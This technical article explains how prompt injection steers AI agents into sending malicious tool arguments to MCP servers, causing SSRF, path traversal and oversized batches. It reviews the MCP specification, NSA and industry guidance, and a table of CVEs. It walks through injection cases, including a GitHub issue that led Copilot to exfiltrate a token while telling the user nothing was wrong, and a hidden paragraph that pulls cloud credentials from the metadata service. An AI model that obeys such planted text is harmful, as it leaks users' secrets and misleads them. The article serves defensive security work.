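# Prompt-injected AI agents and malicious tool arguments: server-side request forgery, path traversal and unbounded batch requests

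## How an agent fills in a tool call, and how injected text gets into it

An AI agent is a language model with access to programs that can act on its behalf, such as by fetching a web page, reading a file or querying a database. Each of these functions is a tool, and the program that offers it is a tool server. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the tool arguments, which are the values the tool needs, such as a web address or a file name.

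The model composes a tool call's arguments from the text in its context, and some of that text comes from strangers. A web page, an email or a bug report can contain sentences that steer the model towards a value the user never wanted, such as a URL that points into a company's private network, a file path that leads out of the folder the tool should stay in, or a list so long that the server runs out of memory or time. Programmers have had to deal with such values in form fields and query strings since the early web, and now they also have to deal with them in a language model's output.

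### One call from start to finish

Most agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 version, defines three roles. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It connects to the model, keeps the conversation and handles the user's consent. The host runs one or more clients, and each client connects to exactly one server. The server may be a process on the user's machine or a service on the internet.

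Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news page, and the host has a connection to a server that fetches pages. The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server answers with the name of each tool, a description in ordinary English, and a schema in JSON Schema, a notation for the fields a piece of data must have and the type of each. MCP's reference example of a fetching server has a tool named `fetch`, for which Archestra's *Model Context Protocol Servers*, a catalogue, lists a single required field: `url`, of type string. The host puts this definition into the prompt next to the user's question. The model then produces a tool name and arguments where it would otherwise produce an answer, and the client sends them to the server in a `tools/call` message. Without the metadata on protocol version and client, the message looks like this:

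```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fetch",
    "arguments": { "url": "https://example.com/news" }
  }
}
```

The server runs its code with that URL and returns the text of the page. The host adds the text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either answers the user or writes another call. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* (August 2025), a security researcher's account of the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor, describes this as a feedback loop. The model writes the arguments for the next tool from text that includes the previous tool's output.

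The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them by itself. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the interface to whoever builds the host.

Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs. This protects the user's privacy and keeps one server from looking into another. It also means the fetching server gets a tool name and a URL, with nothing to show whether the user typed the URL, the model composed it, or a stranger's web page supplied it.

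### Why the model follows text it was only meant to read

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will later read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the agent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may comply.

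The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into a form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and instructions and data are both just tokens in that sequence. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve this problem.

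VS Code, for example, sends the system's instructions, the user's question and the tool's output as separate JSON entries, each labeled with its role. The service then combines them into a single text for the model, with only special markers to separate them. Training is supposed to teach the model to obey text in the user's role and to treat text in the tool's role only as information.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which role each passage had been given. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then wrapped messages from real users as tool output. Across four models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76–88% that these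 messages were user text, so their wording affected the model's internal representation of role more than the markers did.

Ye and colleagues also tested how this affects behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, they kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The four models in the classifier tests had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and whether the finding applies to larger models is an open question. It would explain why training against known attacks helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model can learn to recognise familiar phrasings of an attack and still be unable to identify reliably who wrote the text.

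### From planted sentence to argument value

The GitHub researcher planted text in an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or discussion thread, and then asked Copilot about it as any user might. The model, GPT-4o, called a tool named `get_issue`, which returned the issue's text to the conversation. The text contained instructions to read the file where Copilot kept the user's GitHub access token and then open a page on the researcher's site with the token in the address. GPT-4o followed both instructions, passing the file's path as an argument to the file-reading tool and the page's URL as an argument to the page-fetching tool. The user saw only a sentence saying there was nothing to worry about.

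The attacker did not know the secret token, so they supplied a template for that URL and the model filled in the token from the user's disk. The VS Code team has since changed the fetching tool to ask for confirmation before it opens an unfamiliar address.

Injected text can come from a web page as well as an issue. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), from the software security company Snyk, describes an agent with two MCP servers, one for fetching pages and one for converting files to Markdown. A paragraph that browsers do not display made the model pass the path of a system file to the converter, and then put the file's contents into a URL for the fetching server. The user had not asked for either call. Snyk points out that injected text can also do nothing until the user requests something that needs a tool, and then alter the argument of that call. An altered argument is presumably harder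 to notice, since the user expects the call.

Microsoft (2026) reported injection attempts in public GitHub repositories that use AI assistants, including one in an HTML comment in an issue. Browsers don't display the comment, but the model receives the issue's raw text, which includes it.

### The confused deputy

These attacks do harm mainly because the agent has the authority to do things the attacker cannot do directly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name. It describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The operator's billing records were in the same directory. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records, even though the user had no permission to write there.

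Hardy's compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and it had no way to keep them apart. He found the obvious fixes inadequate, because a rule against names in the system directory would block people with legitimate business there, and a rule against the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. He preferred to have the caller pass a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. Tool calls mostly follow the older pattern, in which the argument is a name in plain text and the permission belongs to the server.

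How much a tool argument can do depends on where the tool's code runs. A fetching server inside a company's network can reach machines that outsiders on the internet can't. A file server has the rights of the account it runs under, and a server for cloud services holds the user's credentials. Microsoft found an example in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a coding agent that runs inside GitHub's automation service. Its shell tool could run in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but its file-reading tool ran in the main process, which still held them. In Microsoft's lab, injected text steered the file-reading tool to a system file that lists the process's settings, including an API key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in May 2026.

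David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the model can call. The server is also a deputy, since it acts for the model as the model acts for the user. Because the server is ordinary code, it can refuse a value even when injected text has caused the model to send it.

This second deputy is easy to overlook when it runs on a developer's own machine. Many MCP servers communicate through standard input and output. The client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it, without opening a network port. A flaw in such a server can be dangerous even though no outsider can connect to it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) retells Snyk's account of one such flaw, CVE-2025-5277, in `aws-mcp-server`, which ran commands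 for Amazon's cloud. The server's check on each command allowed a second, unrelated command at the end.

An attacker who could not reach the server could still publish a code repository with an instruction hidden in one file. A developer opens the repository, has the assistant read that file, and later asks for a list of storage buckets. The model writes the expected command with the attacker's addition at the end, and the server runs both with the developer's privileges. In Snyk's test, the developer had to point the assistant at the file explicitly, and the editor asked for approval before the call, though Snyk expected most people to give it. The maintainer finished fixing the flaw two days after Snyk's report, in April 2025.

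PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, training material for security testers, notes that an MCP server on the web is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them. If the server lacks authentication, an attacker can also send it a malicious argument directly, without going through the model.

### Three hostile arguments and the types that admit them

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, usually one that only the server can reach. A common target is the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine that can return the machine's credentials. Path traversal uses a file path to reach files outside the folder a program should stay in, for example by including `..`, which stands for the parent folder. An unbounded batch is a list, or a number such as a search depth, that makes one call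 start more operations than the server can handle, even though each item may be harmless on its own.

All three kinds of malicious argument pass an ordinary schema. The address of a metadata service and the path of a password file are both strings, and a list of a hundred thousand URLs is an array of strings, just like a list of two. JSON Schema has keywords that limit the number of items or require a string to match a pattern, but the tool's author has to add them, and no pattern can establish which machine a domain name will lead to when the server connects. According to the documentation for MCP's reference server, *Fetch MCP Server*, the server now refuses by default to fetch private and metadata addresses. The server's code makes that decision after the schema has accepted the value.

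Security engineers describe flaws of this kind by tracing a value from source to sink. The source is where an outsider's data enters a program, and the sink is the operation where unchecked data does harm, such as a network request, a file read or a loop over a list. Mohiuddin, in an Internet-Draft of June 2026 (a proposal to the internet's standards body that anyone may submit), summarizes the SSRF reports against fetching servers as a single path, in which a URL parameter goes to an HTTP client and nothing validates the IP address in between. For an agent, the path is longer because it begins in a web page or an issue and runs through the model's context and the `tools/call` message before reaching the same HTTP client.

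Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examine eight classic web flaws, from SQL injection to SSRF, and argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a sink that was already unsafe, rather than creating the weakness itself. They cite documented cases for five of the flaws and construct the other three by analogy. SSRF is among the constructed ones, which understates the evidence, since Snyk had found that flaw in the Markdown server in 2025. Their list doesn't include path traversal or oversized batches, but the same reasoning applies to both.

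TicketOracle, a concert-listings site built to test server-side request forgery (SSRF), has an assistant with one tool, which fetches a given URL. An administrative interface with user records runs on the same machine and accepts requests only from that machine, so an outsider cannot reach it directly but can post a concert review. In the test, a planted review said that the administrative address was now an approved source of event data. When a user asked what people thought of the concert, the agent fetched the reviews, wrote the administrative address into a second call, and replied with the names and phone numbers from the user records.

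Results varied widely across the seven models, which were tested in April 2026. With no rules about URLs, the planted review worked in six of ten trials on Llama 3.3 70B, five of ten on GPT-oss 120B and none on the other five models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then added a list of permitted URLs to the assistant's instructions. Successes fell to zero on GPT-oss and rose to ten out of ten on Llama. Llama's rise is hard to interpret because the review for this version contained extra text aimed at the list. The zeros also call for caution because the ten trials ran within a single conversation and nobody tuned the wording to each model.

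TicketOracle used the same code for all seven models, and that code would fetch any address a model wrote. The permitted list appeared only in the prompt, where a review could contradict it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application treat the model's output as untrusted input, accept only an event identifier from it, and build the URL itself.

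## Who is supposed to check the arguments: what the specifications and guidance say

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes the server responsible for checking tool arguments. In the version of 28 July 2026, the page on tools lists four things that servers MUST do: validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, rate limit tool invocations and sanitize tool outputs. In a standards document, a capitalised MUST marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can depart from with good reason. The list for clients contains only recommendations, including asking the user to confirm sensitive operations, showing the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, and setting timeouts for tool calls.

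The specification doesn't define which checks count as "validating" input. A fetching server could check only that `url` is a string, or it could look up the domain name and refuse to connect to a private address. The specification also gives no figure for the rate limit, so a developer can pick ten calls a minute or ten thousand. Any such limit restricts only the number of calls, and a single call can contain a hundred thousand URLs.

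The page recommends showing inputs to the user to protect against data leaks. A user might well notice a secret token at the end of a URL. An unfamiliar domain name is harder to judge, because the user can't tell from the screen that it resolves to a private address.

When a server refuses an argument, the client should pass the error to the model so it can correct the value and try again. This helps when the model has written a date in the wrong format. But a model following injected text gets the same feedback, so the server has to expect further attempts and apply the same check to each.

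### Where the specification is more precise

The specification's explicit rule on path traversal covers resources but not tools. Resources are files or other data that a server offers and a client requests by URI. A server that offers resources with `file://` addresses MUST sanitize file paths to prevent directory traversal, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) page on resources. A tool that takes a path as an argument may read the same disk, but only the general duty to validate inputs applies to it.

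Roots, a feature that looked like a boundary for file tools, has the client send the server a list of directories the client considers relevant. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes the list as guidance, not access control, and recommends that servers stay within it. The July version of the protocol deprecated the feature. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gave two main reasons: few clients and servers used Roots, and servers never had to respect it.

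Developers are now supposed to pass directories through tool parameters, resource URIs or the server's configuration. Configuration is much safer than tool parameters when an agent reads untrusted text. The model writes the tool parameters, so injected text can change a directory passed that way, but it can't directly change a setting that the operator fixed when starting the server.

The July version also gave the model more values to pass between calls. It removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart between two calls now returns an identifier, which the model sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The tools page calls this identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to check on every call whether the caller may use it. Hardy drew the same distinction between a file's name and the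 permission to open it. Here the documentation does describe how to check a particular argument, but it labels the advice non-binding.

The July version's rules for schemas are much more detailed. In JSON Schema, the `$ref` keyword lets one schema include another by pointing to it, sometimes with a web address. A program that follows these pointers automatically will send a request to any address the schema's author chose. A malicious server could exploit this for SSRF by putting a private address in a tool definition, and such a client would request that address before anyone had called a tool.

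Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore forbids clients and servers to fetch network references automatically. They may offer a mode that does so, but it must be off by default. That mode should fetch only from hosts on an allowlist, or at least refuse private addresses, loopback addresses (the machine itself) and link-local addresses (a range that includes the metadata service). It should also have timeouts and size limits and log the addresses it fetches. If a schema fails to validate because of an unresolved reference, the program should reject it rather than treat it as permitting everything.

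The same page warns that a malicious author can use keywords such as `anyOf` and `allOf` to combine so many schemas into one that the validator runs out of time or memory. Implementations should set limits, for instance on the depth of the schema, the total number of subschemas or the time for each validation. The page doesn't give numbers for these limits either, but it does name the quantities to limit, which the specification doesn't do for tool arguments.

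A further addition lets a server's author mark an argument for the client to copy into an HTTP header, where a proxy or firewall can check it without parsing the whole message. This works only for strings, integers and booleans, so a proxy could inspect a URL or a file path but not a list of URLs. A proxy could not inspect any arguments when the server runs as a local subprocess.

### SSRF in MCP's Security Best Practices

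The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a companion to the specification, has a long passage on SSRF. In the July 2026 copy, the passage describes a malicious server attacking the client.

The attack happens while the client is finding out how to log in. MCP uses OAuth, a standard for granting programs limited access through tokens. The server refuses the client's first request and returns the URL of a document that explains where to get a token. The client then fetches that URL. A malicious server can instead return the address of the metadata service, and a client on a cloud machine may retrieve the machine's credentials. Error messages in a later request can then reveal details of the response to the attacker.

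With an injected agent, the roles are reversed. An honest server receives the URL in a tool argument and makes the dangerous request itself. The SSRF advice in the *Security Best Practices* is addressed to MCP clients, not to developers of fetching tools. Clients that run on a server MUST consider SSRF when they fetch OAuth URLs. They SHOULD require HTTPS, block private addresses and check the target of each redirect, and their operators should consider a proxy that blocks internal destinations. Nearly all of this would work just as well in a fetching tool, since the danger lies in the request, whichever program makes it.

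The page's section on confused deputies could mislead the same developer. It covers a proxy that lets an attacker reuse consent the user gave earlier. This problem is narrower than the one Hardy described and does not involve tool arguments.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers have since revised the page. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026), a security company's monthly list, dates the revision to 28 July, the same day as the new specification. As of late August, the draft version extended the SSRF passage to authorization servers, which issue tokens, because some of them fetch a URL supplied by an unknown client. The passage still didn't cover a tool server that fetches a URL supplied by a model.

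For more detail, the page refers developers to the SSRF prevention cheat sheet from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security. The cheat sheet covers input validation, allowlists and network-level controls. OWASP also included SSRF in its 2021 list of the ten most critical risks to web applications. The advice a tool's author needs is therefore older than MCP, but MCP's own documentation doesn't connect it to tools.

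### The Internet-Draft: neither side has checked

Anas Mohiuddin Syed makes that connection in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), the Internet-Draft that traced the SSRF reports on fetching servers to a missing check on the IP address. He writes that the host trusts the server to keep its tools' effects within proper limits, while the server assumes that the arguments come from an authorized host that has already vetted them. He argues that both assumptions are often false.

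When a coding assistant forwards a URL to a fetching server, the assistant's developers may assume that the server refuses internal addresses, while the server's developers may assume that the assistant has asked its user. If both are wrong, nobody has checked the URL, even though each program behaves as its developers intended. Since injected text can shape any argument, Syed concludes that servers MUST treat every argument as untrusted.

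Making the server responsible also makes practical sense, because the server looks up the domain name and opens the file. It can therefore find out which address or file a value actually points to, while the host has only the text of the value.

Syed also claims that the MCP specification contains no normative security requirements, meaning ones that bind anyone who implements the standard, but this is wrong if taken literally. When he published the draft in June 2026, the current specification, dated 25 November 2025, already stated on its tools page that servers MUST validate all tool inputs (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Other binding rules concern logins. The authorization rules in the July 2026 version require a server to verify that each access token was issued for that server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

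An auditor could hardly fail a server under the rule "validate all tool inputs", because almost any check satisfies it. The rules in Syed's draft are specific enough to test. A server must check the IP address when it connects and repeat the check for every redirect it follows. A file tool must have access only to the directories it needs, and it must not expose the whole disk unless the operator has explicitly configured that. But the draft has no rule on the length of a list or the number of operations in a call, so it does no more than the specification to prevent oversized batches.

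Syed's rules don't bind anyone, however. The draft's record at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards, lists it as an individual submission, so no working group has adopted it. He intended it to be informational, and it was due to expire on 3 December 2026. One of its rules is already out of date because it forbids servers from processing tool calls before the opening handshake between client and server is complete, and the July specification abolished that handshake.

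The draft's evidence is also limited. Syed wrote a scanner, mcp-safeguard, that sends a server three test requests: one to a harmless external site, one that redirects to a restricted address, and one to the metadata service. It detected SSRF on servers set up for the test, but he leaves trials on production servers to future work. The public reports he cites show that the flaw occurs in real servers, but not how often.

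### Advice from the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI

The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes the protocol's design as flexible and underspecified. It quotes a statement in MCP's documentation that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. The agency concludes that an MCP system's security depends mainly on how carefully people implement it.

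The NSA advises developers to check each tool call against a well-defined schema, the expected range of values and the context in which the server will use those values. Its example is a mathematical tool with an extra parameter for context. An attacker could use that parameter to make the tool read or write files while the formula and the result both look valid. A schema check alone would presumably miss this, since the malicious value can have the right type.

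For URLs, the guidance recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods. It also recommends explicitly denying a server access to any file system or internal network it doesn't need, which would limit the damage from both SSRF and path traversal. For batches, the NSA advises checking for oversized inputs and warns that floods of prompts, recursive tasks and legitimate but overly complex requests can exhaust a server. It notes that such requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use and suggests no limits.

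The NSA also wants developers to block or restrict the forwarding of parameters whose source is unclear. An MCP server is poorly placed to do this because it receives no information about where a value came from. The host has the conversation, so it could at least try to trace the value to its origin. But the server has more information about what the argument will do, so a thorough check needs both the host and the server.

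*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) was published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and edited by employees of NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google. It sorts almost forty threats by how specific they are to MCP. It lists path traversal as a conventional threat and "overreliance on the LLM" as one specific to MCP. Overreliance occurs when developers build an overly permissive tool because they assume the model will use it correctly. The coalition warns that injected text can manipulate even a capable model, and that an operator may later replace the model with a weaker one. A server that relies on the model's caution can therefore become less safe even if its code stays the same.

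The coalition therefore advises that tools should not rely on the model to validate inputs or enforce constraints, and that developers should treat everything a model generates as they would treat input from an unknown user. Developers should validate inputs against allowlists at every trust boundary (any point where data passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust) and convert file paths to a standard form before checking them. The coalition also prefers narrow tools to powerful ones, such as a tool that runs one prepared database query over a tool that runs any query. The model has fewer values to fill in when it uses a narrow tool, so an attacker has less to influence.

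The coalition calls for payload limits on every connection, including local ones, to guard against oversized requests. It also warns of "denial of wallet", in which an attacker triggers so many model or tool calls that the operator faces a huge bill. Like the NSA, it leaves the specific limits to the implementer.

The paper recommends support for Roots as a control on file access, but MCP deprecated the feature six months later. In the coalition's issue tracker, imolloy has asked for a revision to match the new specification (*Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*).

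### When opening any URL is the tool's job

People also disagree about whether a tool that accepts any URL is flawed. Syed cites three public issues on MCP's reference fetching server and one on Microsoft's server for Playwright, a program that automates web browsers. The first three concern the missing IP check. The Playwright issue describes access to internal services and to the user's logged-in sessions, which are exposed because the browser may run with the user's own profile.

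Some maintainers regard this as intended behaviour, since a browser or fetching tool exists to open the URLs it is given. There are good reasons for this view. Developers use browser tools to test applications on their own machines, and employees ask agents about pages on a company intranet. A tool that refused every private address would be useless for both. The injection also happens before the tool is involved, when the host lets untrusted text influence the model. An operator can protect certain machines by blocking access to them in the network, where one rule covers every program. A simple filter inside the tool may create false confidence, because a redirect or DNS rebinding can get past it.

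The people who report these issues want tools to refuse private addresses by default. They have reason to want a check in ordinary code, because no host can reliably keep injected text from influencing a model. Network rules protect only operators who set them up, and the NSA observes that developers can deploy open-source MCP servers quickly without fully understanding the security implications. Many of these developers will keep the default settings.

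The specification doesn't settle the matter, because both sides can claim to validate their inputs. A maintainer can point to a check that the URL is well formed, and a reporter can reply that a different check was needed.

The server can't distinguish a URL the user typed, such as the address of a test page on their own machine, from one an attacker planted in a review, so it needs one default for both. After a wrong refusal, the user has to change a setting, while a wrong request can expose the machine's credentials. It is therefore safer to refuse private addresses unless the operator allows them, at least for tools whose main purpose is to read public pages. MCP's maintainers were similarly cautious with `$ref`, requiring any mode that fetches network references to be off by default.

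Restricting addresses is harder for a browser tool. One of its main uses is testing local pages, so blocking the user's own machine would disrupt ordinary work, though hardly anyone testing a web page needs the metadata service. Blocking private addresses would also not prevent all of the reported harm, because an injected agent running with the user's browser profile could still open the user's logged-in webmail, which has a public address.

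## Reported cases: URLs that make a tool server call internal addresses

The MCP server mcp-webresearch gives an agent a web browser. Its `visit_page` tool opens a URL and returns the page's text. Version 0.1.7 checks only the URL's protocol, such as `https`, so it also opens internal addresses. This flaw is registered as CVE-2026-65056. VulnCheck's advisory, *mcp-webresearch Server-Side Request Forgery*, identifies prompt injection as the way an attacker can control the URL.

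### From a summary to stolen credentials

Suppose this server runs on a rented cloud machine. A user asks the agent to summarise a public article to which an attacker has added a paragraph that human readers won't notice. The model calls `visit_page` with the article's URL. The server approves the URL's protocol, opens the page and returns its text, including the attacker's paragraph.

In that paragraph, the attacker has written that the article continues at a second address, on the host 169.254.169.254, which is the cloud's metadata service. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and calls `visit_page` again with that address. The server approves the protocol again, and the browser sends the request.

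The older version of the metadata service requires no password because outsiders can't reach it directly. It returns temporary credentials that programs on the machine normally use to log in to other cloud services, such as file storage. The tool server handles this reply like any other page, and the host adds it to the conversation, which puts the credentials in the model's context.

VulnCheck's description ends here, but a third call can send the credentials to the attacker. The attacker's paragraph only has to ask the model to open a URL on the attacker's site with the credentials added to the end. GitHub's researcher extracted Copilot's access token in the same way. Until the credentials expire, the attacker can use them from another computer with all the permissions the cloud customer gave the machine.

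A server that refuses only private addresses would allow the third call, which goes to a public address, so the second call is the one to stop.

VulnCheck rates the flaw's severity 8.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its advisory lists all versions up to 0.1.7 as affected and gives no fixed version. The flaw was added to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on 21 July 2026, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-65056 Detail* (2026). Criminals already use SSRF to steal cloud credentials from software other than MCP servers. Arghire (2026) reported such attacks on MLflow, a machine-learning platform, in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

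### When the attacker never sees the reply

The attack on `visit_page` works because the tool returns the internal service's reply. In blind SSRF, the attacker chooses where the request goes but doesn't see the reply.

Billieres found that the login attack described in MCP's *Security Best Practices* worked against MCP's official Python and TypeScript client libraries. The libraries did not check that the URL a malicious server supplied belonged to that server's domain before fetching it.

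A tool server could have the same weakness if a tool reported only success or failure, as one that sends notifications to a URL might. Blind SSRF can't deliver credentials by itself, but it can still do damage if an internal service acts on the request alone, for example by restarting a job. Error messages or response times may also show the attacker which internal addresses exist.

### When the server attaches its own credential

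Some tool servers log in to other services on the user's behalf by adding a stored credential to each outgoing request. If an attacker can choose the destination, the server sends the credential to the attacker.

In *Your MCP Server Is an Attacker's Dream*, a talk based on security assessments, Mahajan describes such a flaw on an unnamed platform. The platform's interface for managing credentials was designed never to return the secret values. But the platform also had a tool that could send a web request to any URL, using any of more than a hundred stored credentials. The caller supplied the URL and a reference to a credential, and the platform looked up the secret and put it in a header of the request. An attacker could collect all the secrets by giving the address of their own machine and going through the references one by one.

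Mahajan recommends that the server attach each credential only to requests for the service it belongs to. Blocking private addresses wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the attacker's machine can have a public address. Searching the tool's output for secrets wouldn't have helped either, because the secret went out in the request and didn't have to appear in a reply.

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-26118. Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) reports that an attacker with low privileges could make the server send a request to an address they controlled and capture the server's managed identity token. Azure issues this credential to programs so that they don't need a stored password. Microsoft fixed the flaw in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026).

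Grafana's MCP server shows why the credential and the destination need separate protection. The server holds a token for an account on Grafana, a program for monitoring computer systems. It let callers name the Grafana site to contact in an HTTP header, `X-Grafana-URL`. Grafana Labs disclosed in *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) that the server sent the token to whatever address the header contained. The July fix stopped the server from sending the token to other hosts.

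However, the server still connected to those hosts and returned their replies. Fogel (2026) demonstrated this in *Valid, But Never Issued*, written for Pillar Security, using a stand-in for an internal service. The first fix worked, as the token didn't arrive, but the caller still received the service's reply. Fogel could also choose the method and headers of each request, which was enough to complete a simulated version of the two-step exchange that hardened metadata services require. A tool that only opens pages could not complete that exchange. Grafana Labs published this second flaw in August as *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026).

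### A forged request without a fooled agent

In Grafana's case, the address came from a header, which is normally set by the client program, not the model. mcp-atlassian, a popular server that connects agents to Atlassian's project tracker Jira and its wiki Confluence, also took the address from headers. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* explains in a review of several MCP flaws that the server read two headers to decide which Atlassian site to contact and validated neither.

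By default, mcp-atlassian also accepted connections from the whole local network without a login. Anyone on the same office or café network could send it a request with an address of their choice in the header, without needing an agent to read a planted instruction. Pluto Security, which disclosed the flaw (CVE-2026-27826), reported more than four million downloads of the project. Version 0.17.0 added protection against SSRF, including an optional allowlist of domains.

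A login requirement would have kept such a stranger out of mcp-atlassian, but it doesn't stop an injected agent, because the agent's host already has a valid login. Fogel makes this point about Grafana, which added optional authentication after his report. He says that authentication controls who may use a tool, and that a separate control has to limit where the tool can connect. A check on the destination would have blocked requests to internal addresses from both the stranger and the injected agent.

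### Five fixes and a prediction

Anas Mohiuddin Syed (Mohiuddin in news reports), whose Internet-Draft appears in the previous section, argued in May 2026 that SSRF in MCP servers has a structural cause. If so, he predicted, teams that share neither code nor an owner would all produce the same flaw. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), by October he had reported it to five organisations that then fixed it: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

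NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which includes a tool for calling web services. An attacker needed to control only the path of a URL. A crafted path could lead to a page on the intended service that redirected the request elsewhere. The Toolbox followed the redirect without checking the new IP address, so the request could reach an internal service. The record lists "a malicious data-driven prompt" as one way to supply the path. Releases from 0.3.0 through 1.4.0 have the flaw. In the fixed version, operators can permit or block ranges of IP addresses, and the Toolbox also protects against DNS rebinding.

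JPMorgan's documentation search server has two tools that fetch content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched a caller's URL. Syed lists the finding as medium severity and says the bank confirmed it and deployed a fix.

Weaviate fixed the flaw by restricting its Google module's endpoint settings to Google API hosts. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, also fetched externally supplied URLs. Syed said five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

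These fixes show that a cloud company, a bank and two public bodies can independently make the same mistake, but not how common it is. Syed found all five, and calculating a rate would require the number of servers he examined. The prediction was also fairly likely to come true, because SSRF was on OWASP's 2021 list of major web risks, and a common flaw will turn up in unrelated projects if someone looks at enough of them. If MCP itself encourages the mistake, tool servers should have it more often than ordinary web services that accept URLs, which could be tested by comparing the two.

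JPMorgan's server is probably the best evidence for a structural cause. Someone on the project knew that a fetching tool needs an allowlist, but the second tool went without one. When each tool does its own checking, developers can forget the check whenever they add a tool. A single fetching function that all tools must use would remove that risk.

Other researchers have also found the flaw, which makes the pattern more convincing than if one person had reported every case. VulnCheck credits George Chen with the finding in mcp-webresearch, and Pillar Security reported the missing login and the second SSRF flaw in Grafana's server. Reports have continued into December. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) covers a flaw in mcp-fetch-server, which its maintainer fixed in version 1.2.0. OffSeq had no record of attacks on it as of 2 December.

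| Server and flaw | How the attacker set the destination | CVSS score | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-webresearch, CVE-2026-65056 | URL in a tool argument | 8.3 | None listed | VulnCheck |
| Google MCP Toolbox, CVE-2026-14540 | Path that led to a redirect | 8.0 | After 1.4.0 | NVD |
| Azure MCP Server, CVE-2026-26118 | User-supplied input | 8.8 | 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17 | Blueinfy, GitLab |
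| Grafana MCP, CVE-2026-15583 | Request header | 8.6 | 0.17.1 | Grafana Labs |
| Grafana MCP, CVE-2026-19516 | Request header | 9.1 | 1.1.0 | Grafana Labs |
| mcp-atlassian, CVE-2026-27826 | Request header | 8.2 | 0.17.0 | Bishop Fox |
| mcp-fetch-server, CVE-2026-141591 | URL that passed a faulty check | 9.2 | 1.2.0 | OffSeq |

Small differences between these scores mean little, because the scorers used different versions of CVSS. VulnCheck scored the flaw in mcp-fetch-server 9.2 under version 4.0 and 8.6 under version 3.1. Google rated the flaw in its own software 8.0 under version 4.0, while Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* lists it at 6.1 under version 3. The scores also measure a flaw's general severity, but an attack can do less harm to an operator whose server runs on a machine with no cloud credentials and no other internal machines on its network.

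### Why simple checks fail

The flaw in mcp-fetch-server was in `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, two functions meant to prevent SSRF. Several other servers also had checks that an attacker could bypass. If a check only compares the URL's host with a list of forbidden hosts, such as `localhost` and 169.254.169.254, an attacker can bypass it because the same machine can have many names and the same address can be written in many ways.

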